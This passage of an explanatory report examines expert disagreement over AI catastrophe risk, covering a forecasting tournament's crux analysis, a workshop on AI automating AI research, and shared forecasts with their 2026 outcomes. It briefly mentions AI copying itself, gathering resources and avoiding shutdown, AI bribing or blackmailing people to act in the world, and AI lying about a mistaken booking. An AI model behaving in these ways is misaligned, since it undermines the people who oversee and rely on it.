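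The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. But three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after GPT-4's release, and only one mentioned a better understanding of a historical argument about how often other species died out after humans arose. There was no comparison group that followed the news but skipped the discussions, so it is hard to attribute much of even this small change to the discussions.

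Small changes of view may be normal in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. In many of those collaborations, the scholars could at least test their disagreement with an experiment.

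### Did the two sides understand each other?

Critics of the tournament had suspected that superforecasters never understood the case for AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by asking every participant at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups gave fairly similar answers. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, that many things would have to go wrong, and that most of the argument for extinction was theoretical. Sceptics knew that the concerned group was worried about rapid progress, the technical difficulty of alignment, and competition that rewards carelessness. The sceptics also mentioned instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown.

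A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study pointed out that the concerned group's list began with the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics left this claim out when they described the concerned group's case. They had made the opposite claim themselves, that many things must go wrong, so they may have learned their opponents' individual arguments without seeing where those arguments started.

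Still, ignorance of the other side's case no longer explains the disagreement well. More discussion of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap between 20% and 0.12%.

### Measuring what a crux is worth

The researchers then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four. The researchers ranked the questions using two measures.

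The value of information is how much one person can expect to learn about the big question from the answer to a smaller one. Suppose someone's forecast of catastrophe is *p*. They give some event a chance *c*, and would change their forecast to *p₁* if it happened and *p₀* if it didn't. Their uncertainty now is:

*H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)*

This is zero for someone who is certain and highest at 50%. The value of the event is the uncertainty that its outcome would remove on average:

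*Value of information = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]*

Dividing the result by *H(p)* gives a percentage. An event that scores 100% would remove all of the person's uncertainty about the forecast. Suppose someone's forecast is 20% and they give an event a 35% chance. They would raise their forecast to 28% if the event happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. That event scores about 2%, which makes it a good question by the study's standards.

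The value of discrimination measures whether an answer would bring two people closer together. If their forecasts are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is:

*D(a, b) = (a − b) × [log(a / (1 − a)) − log(b / (1 − b))]*

The first factor is the ordinary gap between them. The second is the gap between the logarithms of their odds, which gives differences between very small probabilities more weight than subtraction would. The value of discrimination is then:

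*Value of discrimination = D(a, b) − [c × D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − c) × D(a₀, b₀)]*

A positive result means the two people can expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative result means they can expect to disagree more. The two people usually assign the event different probabilities, so the researchers combine these by converting them to odds, multiplying the odds and taking the square root.

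A hypothetical example in percentage points shows why even a good crux does little to narrow the gap between two forecasts. Person A is worried about AI and person B is not.

| | Chance of the event | Forecast now | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 26% | 16% |
| B | 10% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.056% |
| Gap in points | | 19.9 | 25.5 | 15.94 |

On A's odds, the expected gap is 0.4 × 25.5 + 0.6 × 15.94 = 19.8 points, which is hardly any change. On B's odds, it is 0.1 × 25.5 + 0.9 × 15.94 = 16.9 points, a fall of three points.

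People with consistent beliefs cannot expect their own forecast to move in a particular direction. If A expected to be at 17% next year, A should say 17% now. A's two possible forecasts, weighted by A's own odds, average exactly 20%. So on A's odds, only B's forecast is expected to change, rising from 0.1% to 0.23%, which narrows the gap by about a tenth of a percentage point. On B's odds, B's forecast is expected to stay at 0.1% and A's to fall to an average of 17%, because B thinks the event probably won't happen and A will then have to lower the forecast.

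Each of them expects the other's forecast to change, and only A's has room to change much. If they agreed on the chance of the event, the expected gap in points would not shrink. The study's method of combining their odds gives the event a chance of about 21%, which makes the expected gap 18 points.

The same logic limits how much any sceptic could expect to learn. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a one-in-ten chance that they will end up above 1%, because that possibility alone would bring the average of their possible later forecasts above 0.1%.

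### What the next few years could settle

The best crux that Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR, a group that measures how long a task AI can complete, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could, outside the laboratory, copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, this question had the largest expected reduction in disagreement.

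Even so, learning what METR found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The pair in the middle of the ranking were a sceptic at 0.2%, whom the researchers called Blake, and a concerned participant at 22.9%, whom they called Yael. If METR found these abilities, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so they would disagree more. If it didn't, Blake would stay at about 0.2% and Yael would fall to 19.4%. On the logarithmic measure, the expected reduction is 5.35%, which the researchers translate into 1.2 of the 22.7 points between them. With plain subtraction, it is closer to one point.

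Most of the expected agreement would come from the concerned group becoming a little less worried as years passed without the danger appearing, rather than from a discovery that made the two sides meet in the middle, which is how people often imagine a crux. The median sceptic would become ten times as worried if METR did find these abilities, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave that only a 1% chance of happening.

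The two groups were mostly uncertain about different things. The table gives the share of the median participant's uncertainty that each answer would remove.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 0% | 2.43% |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 0.90% | 1.35% |
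| Superforecasters become almost sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 0% | 2.04% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.01% | 1.51% |

For both groups, the most informative event before 2030 was a change of mind among people like themselves. Responding to such a change can be more than deference, because if people whose reasoning you trust become much more worried, they have probably seen something that would worry you too. But if the alignment researchers became less worried, most of the concerned group would too, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question would not change their views at all. The researchers probably won't change their minds, and the concerned group would then become slightly more worried, so this question was likely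 to widen the disagreement. Waiting for peers is also an awkward basis for progress, because somebody has to change their mind for another reason first.

Several popular topics turned out to be useless as cruxes. The median participant in each group would not change their forecast of catastrophe if American economic growth reached 4% a year, or if AI systems wrote successful apps and academic articles. The groups disagreed sharply about whether the American government would require tests before companies deploy AI. The concerned group put the chance at 80% and the sceptics put it at 10%. But the answer would not change either group's median forecast of catastrophe, so people can argue about testing for a long time without addressing their disagreement about catastrophe.

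The concerned group put the chance of the world economy growing more than 15% in a single year by 2070 at 43%, and the sceptics put it at 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said that such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. The concerned group was itself split six to five. Some participants took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had controlled powerful AI well enough to profit from it.

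These numbers are for single questions. Nobody asked how forecasts would change if several surprising things happened together, and resolving several cruxes might close much more of the gap than resolving one. There may also be better questions that weren't found in the eight weeks of searching. When the researchers used each person's own best crux instead of the group's, the median share of uncertainty it would remove rose to 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics.

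The participants' answers about hypothetical futures were also unstable. One question was about two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the chance of existential catastrophe to 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, below their original forecast. Concerned participants often expected new policies to have little effect on their forecasts, but some lowered them during the study mainly because AI was getting political attention. So people can only roughly predict what will change their minds.

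People can also disagree about a forecast because they read the question differently. James, a sceptic, thought METR might report the abilities in a very weak form, "Yes, but only barely", while a worried reader could picture an AI that nobody could stop. The two might give different forecasts even if they agreed completely about how likely each case was.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The median sceptic put the probability at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%.

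At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes. These were extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives below 4 out of 10, in each case because of AI. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance that at least one would happen and the sceptics gave 30%. They disagreed mainly about when. (The figures are medians, so the columns do not add up to 100%.)

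| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics thought a bad outcome of this kind before 2100 was about 60 times as likely as an existential catastrophe. Part of the original dispute was therefore about whether AI could kill everyone, including people on remote islands. But the groups also disagreed about catastrophes that would leave survivors. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%.

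The similar totals make the groups look more alike than they are. Extinction and survival in misery both count as bad outcomes, so two people can both reach 30% while fearing quite different things. Timing also matters for what to do now, because someone who expects the danger after 2200 can leave most of the work to later generations, who will know far more about it. Nobody has shown that people can forecast over centuries. Most research on forecasting skill covers political events up to two years ahead, and many participants stressed how speculative their answers were.

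The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. The sceptics' date was about 350 years after they expected AI to become better than people at most mental work. To explain the delay, they argued that the last few tasks might be the hardest to automate, as they have been with self-driving cars, that robots tend to lag behind software, and that an AI would need physical abilities to control physical resources. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI but not use it widely, because of its cost or a deliberate decision, compared with 4% from the concerned group.

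This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that technologies take a long time to have an effect after they are invented. The concerned group replied that an AI could act in the world through computers, or by bribing and blackmailing people, and that human-level AI would quickly speed up the research needed to surpass that level.

### Slow change and long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues think the remaining disagreement is partly about how to reason, and not only about AI. Sceptics argued that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, so a claim that it will end within decades needs extraordinary evidence. The concerned group started from what happened to other animals when a cleverer species arrived. Because humans wiped out large mammals on most continents, this group thought the extraordinary claim was that people would survive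 alongside something much cleverer than themselves.

The two groups also trusted different kinds of argument. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, because any step can be wrong and reality is usually messier than the theory. The concerned group was more willing to follow such arguments when there was no close historical precedent.

Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that both sides used the same arithmetic. Sceptics multiplied the probabilities of everything that must happen for humanity to die out and got a low risk, while Teshi's side did the same for everything that must happen for humanity to survive and got a high one. Multiplying a long list of probabilities makes any outcome look unlikely, so the result depends heavily on which outcome someone treats as the default. Multiplying this way also assumes that the steps are independent. If the same mistake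 could make several safeguards fail together, multiplying their individual chances of failure understates the danger, and making the equivalent error with the conditions for survival overstates it.

Readers of the institute's summary argued about which side had the burden of proof. One suggested that the concerned group had to rely on long arguments because nobody has ever built AGI or a technology that kills everyone. A sceptic can point to that record, while anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain why it will happen. Another reader accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned group, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when a position requires them. This reader considered the group's failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records a strong sign that its argument wasn't good enough. The same reader also thought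 the concerned side had more reason to be biased, since people who work on AI safety would be among the most important in history if they were right.

The objection deserves weight, but it proves less than it seems to. The superforecasters had earned their records on different kinds of questions over much shorter periods, and the organizers had picked sceptics whose forecasts were already below 1%. Their refusal to move shows that the argument failed to persuade people who had already rejected it. The burden of proof can't settle the matter either, because the two sides disagree about which claim departs from experience. A third reader asked whether the concerned group also trusted long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If it trusted them only on AI, that would be special pleading rather than a difference in worldview. Rosenberg and colleagues hadn't tested this and listed it as a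 question for further research.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

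| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave the outcomes that occurred about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but both groups gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. The median superforecaster expected the Olympiad gold in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030.

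The experts did better on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the experts did worse on some questions about climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when experts had predicted $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured a sixtieth of what experts had expected and about a thirtieth of what superforecasters had. The experts may have done better on AI only because they were more inclined to expect rapid change in any technology, a tendency that made their climate forecasts worse.

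The scores partly support both styles of reasoning. Individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. This lends some support to the sceptics' habit of expecting slow change. But the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur. A habit that works on most questions can still fail on the one that matters, and on AI, the people who expected less change were further off.

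Near-term accuracy also gave little indication of whose forecasts of extinction risk to trust. The institute compared each participant's accuracy score with their forecasts of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were neither consistently more nor consistently less worried than the rest. This would be expected if the most and least worried people had made similar short-term forecasts, as they largely had in 2022, because similar forecasts get similar scores and so can't show which side is right.

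The institute has since set up panels of experts who forecast AI progress. The next large group of tournament questions comes due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the tournament's experts gave this a 9% chance and its superforecasters 1%.

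## What experts with rival models of AI progress could and could not agree on

One participant in the 2022 tournament noticed nobody there with substantial expertise in machine learning. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed-door workshop that did include such experts. Researchers from leading AI companies, officials, academics and forecasters spent a day and a half discussing how far AI can automate the research that produces better AI. Kapoor took part, as did Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others.

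*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts agreed on much about the present. The leading companies were already using their best models, often before releasing them to the public, to build the next ones, and each new generation took on tasks that had needed a person. One researcher said AI could do some well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would have taken him hours. Another had used his company's internal tools to create about a thousand practice environments for training future models. Participants also broadly agreed that an "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next, was possible and worth preparing for now.

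Participants with strong opinions tended to expect either rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, or slower progress that would level off much earlier. They easily talked past each other because they had different processes in mind. Toner and her colleagues therefore set out four models of what might happen.

### Four models of automated research

In the explosion model, AI at first does a small share of AI research and makes it perhaps 20% faster. That research produces better AI, which takes over harder tasks and speeds up the research tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. Some tasks are hard to automate at first, but research is soon moving so fast that these obstacles don't last. People end up with almost no part in the process and little understanding of it.

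In the fizzle model, AI takes over a growing share of the research in the same way, but the research yields too little to keep the loop going. As a hypothetical example, suppose each advance doubles the speed of research, and the first one takes a year. If every advance needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and in theory an endless series of advances fits into four years. If every advance needs three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27. A company whose AI does nearly all its research could be in either situation, so the amount of automation does not show which model is right.

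Toner and her colleagues name their bottleneck model after Amdahl's law, the rule in computer science that the parts of a system that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can run. If AI wrote all the code and ran all the experiments but people still had to invent new research programmes or operate the data centres, research could go no faster than people did those jobs.

In the expanding-pie model, researchers keep finding that further progress requires a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Research may move very fast, but people remain central to it. The report's diagrams of this model and the bottleneck model come from a post by Kapoor.

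### How much a bottleneck matters

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI does 80 of those hours' work a hundred times faster. That part now takes 0.8 hours. The other 20 hours still take 20, so the project takes 20.8 hours and goes 4.8 times as fast as before. If AI speeds up 99 of the hours instead, the project takes 1.99 hours and goes about 50 times as fast. In general, if *s* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *k* is how many times faster it does that share:

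*Overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − s) + s / k]*

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Limit, however fast AI becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | None |

Once AI is fast, automating more of a project's tasks speeds the project up far more than making the AI faster. If AI has automated 80% of the tasks, making it a million times faster than people would raise the project's overall speed-up only from 4.8 times to 5. Raising the automated share to 99% instead would make the project ten times faster than it was at 80%.

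Both camps can therefore accept Amdahl's law while disagreeing about how much work AI will remain unable to do. A company that has doubled its speed may have automated about half its work, but that doesn't show whether the other half will be harder to automate.

The law also assumes a fixed list of tasks, and the expanding-pie model drops that assumption. Suppose the 80 automated hours lead researchers to discover another 20 hours of work that only people can do. The enlarged project would take 120 hours without AI and 40.8 hours with it, so the speed-up falls from 4.8 times to 2.9 times.

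Two figures about Anthropic roughly illustrate how an eightfold gain in one activity can easily shrink to a twofold gain overall. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. AP (2026) reported METR's November 2026 estimate that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. These figures would be consistent if coding had been 57% of the work and AI made it eight times faster without speeding up anything else. The calculation is crude, because more code isn't the same as faster coding and the two figures compare different periods.

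### Evidence that each side can explain away

The workshop's main finding was that new evidence would probably not settle the argument in advance. Each camp's assumptions let it explain observations that conflict with its view as temporary. Toner and her colleagues give an example for each camp.

In 2025, the leading models struggled to operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could take this as a sign that the models lacked general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame the software that connected them to the screen and predict that performance would jump once that software improved.

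AI was also automating a growing share of research tasks. Someone expecting fast progress could say that this would speed up the automation of the rest. Someone expecting slow progress could reply that the tasks AI had taken over were unusually easy to separate from other work, describe and grade, and that finishing them faster would only bring researchers to the next obstacle sooner.

The reaction to METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic followed this pattern. METR thought the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to three times), and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stressed that METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) In *AI is dramatically accelerating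 AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

Salvaggio (2026) was much less impressed in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. He pointed out that Anthropic had commissioned the study and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, and that the company was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

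These are good reasons to want better evidence, but they do not show that the estimate is too high. Even if the estimate is exactly right, a doubling of speed fits both the early part of an explosion and the 50% row of the table above. METR also found no bottleneck, but as Toner and her colleagues had also foreseen, it is hard to know whether none exists or whether one hasn't started to matter yet.

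### Can either view be proved wrong?

Both camps' views are falsifiable, meaning that some observation would count against each. If AI comes to do all the research and progress still levels off, the explosion model is wrong; if progress takes off, the bottleneck model is wrong.

The explanations in the workshop's two examples can also be proved wrong. If AI struggles with a mouse and keyboard because of poor software, it should improve quickly once someone writes better software. If AI has so far automated only tidy tasks, it should make much slower progress on messy ones, where the instructions are vague, the work involves other people and success is hard to measure. Such explanations become excuses only if their defenders offer a new one each time the last is proved wrong.

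However, the decisive evidence may come very late. AI would probably learn to choose research directions only shortly before it could do everything else, so people might have little time to respond once they discovered that the bottlenecks had been overcome. If the bottlenecks are real, no observation can show that the last one is permanent, because it might still be overcome later. The two views are therefore hard to tell apart early on, when governments most need to know which is right.

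People's behaviour also shows whether they treat a view as open to refutation. Forecasters who expected an explosion whatever happened would not revise their dates as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen have. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland and Larsen's was 2031. By November 2025, Kokotajlo had moved to 2030, Lifland to 2035 and Larsen to 2033. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their dates earlier during 2026.

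Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that self-improving AI would count against their view. But they do not think self-improvement would necessarily lead to superintelligence, so even self-improving AI might not settle the argument.

### Does skill at AI research carry over to everything else?

Workshop participants also disagreed about what would happen outside the AI companies if they automated their research. Some thought it obvious that an AI capable of doing AI research would succeed at most other things. Others thought it would need a lot of costly data from each new field, which the companies don't have. The companies have plenty of data about AI research because they do it themselves.

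Toner and her colleagues trace this disagreement to two questions. They ask how many examples an AI needs to learn a new task (its sample efficiency) and how much a field depends on serial experimentation, in which researchers need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Thinking cannot remove the wait for a slow experiment, although robots can already train in simulation and automated laboratories run some experiments in materials science.

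If AI learns quickly from few examples and can avoid the slow experiments, an explosion inside a company would soon affect everyone. If not, the wider effects would lag, giving governments time to respond. Toner and her colleagues suggest measuring whether sample efficiency improves as companies automate more of their research. That seems a better test than counting automated tasks, because the two camps should expect different results.

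### Why it is hard to stand in the middle

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a position halfway between the two camps is sensible, even though each camp accepts that it could be wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe the two positions as worldviews, in which assumptions, vocabulary, methods and ways of reading evidence reinforce each other. They expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong about nearly everything.

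Predictions are a recurring source of frustration. Kokotajlo's group often asks Narayanan and Kapoor, the two Princeton researchers, what the world will look like in 2027. They answer that it will look much as it did in 2025. The group then asks about 2035 or 2045, and regards the lack of a detailed answer as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think such detail makes sense only for people who already believe that the technology will determine the outcome. They expect political and institutional choices to matter too much for such detailed predictions.

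Narayanan and Kapoor had a similar misunderstanding with Scott Alexander about forecasting. They had predicted that AI would not do much better than teams of trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that evolution never selected people for their forecasting scores, so there was no reason to think humans were near the limit. But Narayanan and Kapoor count tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so their claim was about a trained team with computers, while his objection was about human brains. The three could have cleared this up by agreeing on a definition of human ability, but they would still have disagreed about how predictable elections are.

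Kokotajlo's group expected strong AGI in the early 2030s, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that taking a midpoint between these forecasts makes little sense. Someone who finds both equally plausible has no particular reason to expect strong AGI in the 2050s. It would be more consistent to give each a 50% chance and prepare for both.

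But the workshop described two intermediate positions that are coherent. In one, the expanding-pie model, research speeds up enormously and people keep their place in it. In the other, AI takes over AI research completely, while hospitals, factories and laboratories change slowly for lack of data. Each position has its own account of cause and effect, so neither is just an average of the two camps' forecasts.

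### The search for a near-term disagreement

Lifland and Kapoor had already found some common ground in a public debate in May 2025, which dkalish summarised in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*. Both wanted companies to be more open about what their models can do and governments to prepare for shocks such as sudden job losses. Lifland accepted that Kapoor's slower future was plausible. But Kapoor saw checking AI's work as a lasting job for people, while Lifland thought AI would soon do it better.

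At the CSET workshop two months later, Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked for a question about the next few years on which the two camps strongly disagreed. Such a disagreement would have been very useful because events would soon have shown who was right. They were surprised to find none. Participants in the 2022 tournament had also made similar near-term forecasts despite having very different fears about 2100.

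Carlini responded to this failure by drafting a joint article based on his conversations with both camps. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor helped rewrite it until they were all satisfied, and Asterisk published it in November 2025.

The experts' shared forecasts were fairly cautious. They expected AI to remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, which they thought would probably not happen before 2029. Automating one part of the research process with AI would speed up research, "but not dramatically so", because something else would hold up the rest. They expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with AI unable to discover new science independently.

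They were bolder about benchmarks, the standard tests of AI's abilities. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would match or beat human experts on every benchmark the leading companies were then using, and perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. But none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. AI can do well on average and still make mistakes that no travel agent would, such as booking a flight to London and then lying about it.

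The two teams agreed on some of these forecasts for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI would have the abilities of strong AGI by 2029 because they did not expect such abilities any time soon. Kokotajlo's team only barely agreed, since they considered 2027 plausible but earlier than their median forecasts.

### What they would do, and where they still differed

The experts' policy agreements went beyond general support for openness. They all thought that researchers had not solved alignment, that AI would often stay misaligned in ways tests would miss, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They also agreed that nobody should let current AI run critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or technology companies on its own. They wanted independent audits during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection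 for outside safety researchers, and enough technical experts in government to follow all this.

The experts also agreed that spreading AI through the economy was generally good, partly because defenders could use it, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. They thought news of sudden progress or accidents should get out of AI companies quickly.

The remaining differences were about what would happen as AI approached strong AGI.

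| Question | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| How will strong AGI come about? | Progress will accelerate sharply when AI automates AI research | Only through repeated trial in the real world, which limits the pace |
| What do high benchmark scores mean? | Some are important evidence of how close AI research is to automation | Little about whether AI can do the job |
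| When will AI be reliable at simple errands? | Probably within ten years | Probably much later |
| Can people control strong AGI without solving alignment? | No, because other controls will fail | Alignment helps, but other controls can manage the effects |

Most of what the two teams agreed on concerned the years before AI did anything that would distinguish their views. Their agreement was therefore useful to policymakers but didn't show which team was right. The teams knew this and said they were working together on measurements that would help.

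### The shared forecasts after a year

The forecast about scientific discovery soon failed. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous 80-year-old problem in geometry. In August, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) acknowledged such results but described AI models as nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians.

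In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. On 6 October it released hundreds of papers on open problems. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after*, considered the release arguably the most important event in the history of mathematics. By December, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) included the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis among the results AI had proved.

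The independence of the discoveries is partly disputed. Guillen (2026) recounts in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that the day before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a related one with Levent Alpöge and accused OpenAI of misconduct. Live Science reported that OpenAI denied seeing their unpublished work. But many results followed in October, so the case for independent discovery no longer depends on one proof.

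The two teams expected that AI would still be unable to make discoveries of its own in early 2029, and they made no exception for mathematics. Within a year of their statement, AI was making major mathematical discoveries. A forecast limited to biology or physics might still come true. Mathematics arguably isn't what most people mean by science, and people who expect slow progress thought AI would first master tasks like proofs, which need no laboratory and which a computer can check.

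The forecast about ARC-AGI-3 looks much better. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup. Whether AI has saturated the test, meaning that it matches human experts throughout, depends on whether the adapted setup counts. Either way, progress is at least keeping pace with the forecast, which was for 2027 or 2028.

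It is harder to judge whether AI research has sped up dramatically. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at about twice the pace before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. If so, the shared forecast was wrong by Anthropic's definition. But the two teams did not define "dramatically", and someone used to hearing about hundredfold speed-ups could reasonably call a doubling modest.

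The forecasts about reliability are not due until 2029. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes work in which Kapoor and Narayanan recommend measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. A model that proves theorems may therefore still be bad at arranging travel.

### How the two teams have responded

Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their minds repeatedly. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, expected change sooner, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers moved from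 late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change. It also warned that people could draw vastly different forecasts from METR's trend in task length, depending on how sharply they thought the trend would bend upwards.

METR's study of Anthropic then surprised them. Five days after it appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This figure includes progress from more computing power, so it is not comparable with the scenario's progress multiplier. Less than three months earlier, such a large speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group. The whole group now expected that in 2027 a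 company would be able to replace all its human researchers with AI, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

If such an AI counts as strong AGI, they can no longer fully share the forecast that it will probably not arrive before 2029. The new dates depend heavily on one study of one company, and the forecasters called their explanation of what their model had missed highly preliminary. Several of their methods also extend a recent trend along a straight line or a steady curve, a step that people who expect bottlenecks reject.

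Narayanan's views have changed much less. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology view as correct unless some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes the future unlike the past. In September he commented on a chart Anthropic had published about how much of its research AI was doing. He argued that people were conflating several developments, each of which might happen without the next: handing tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating the whole process, making faster progress, self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

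His main evidence came from software engineering. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, they ship software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects AI research to follow the same course, with people still doing the work between tasks because nobody can specify that work well enough to hand it over. This prediction is consistent with the workshop's bottleneck model. But he wrote before METR published its estimate that AI was already making overall progress at Anthropic much faster. That estimate is evidence about one of the links he had questioned.

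### When common ground turns out to be wrong

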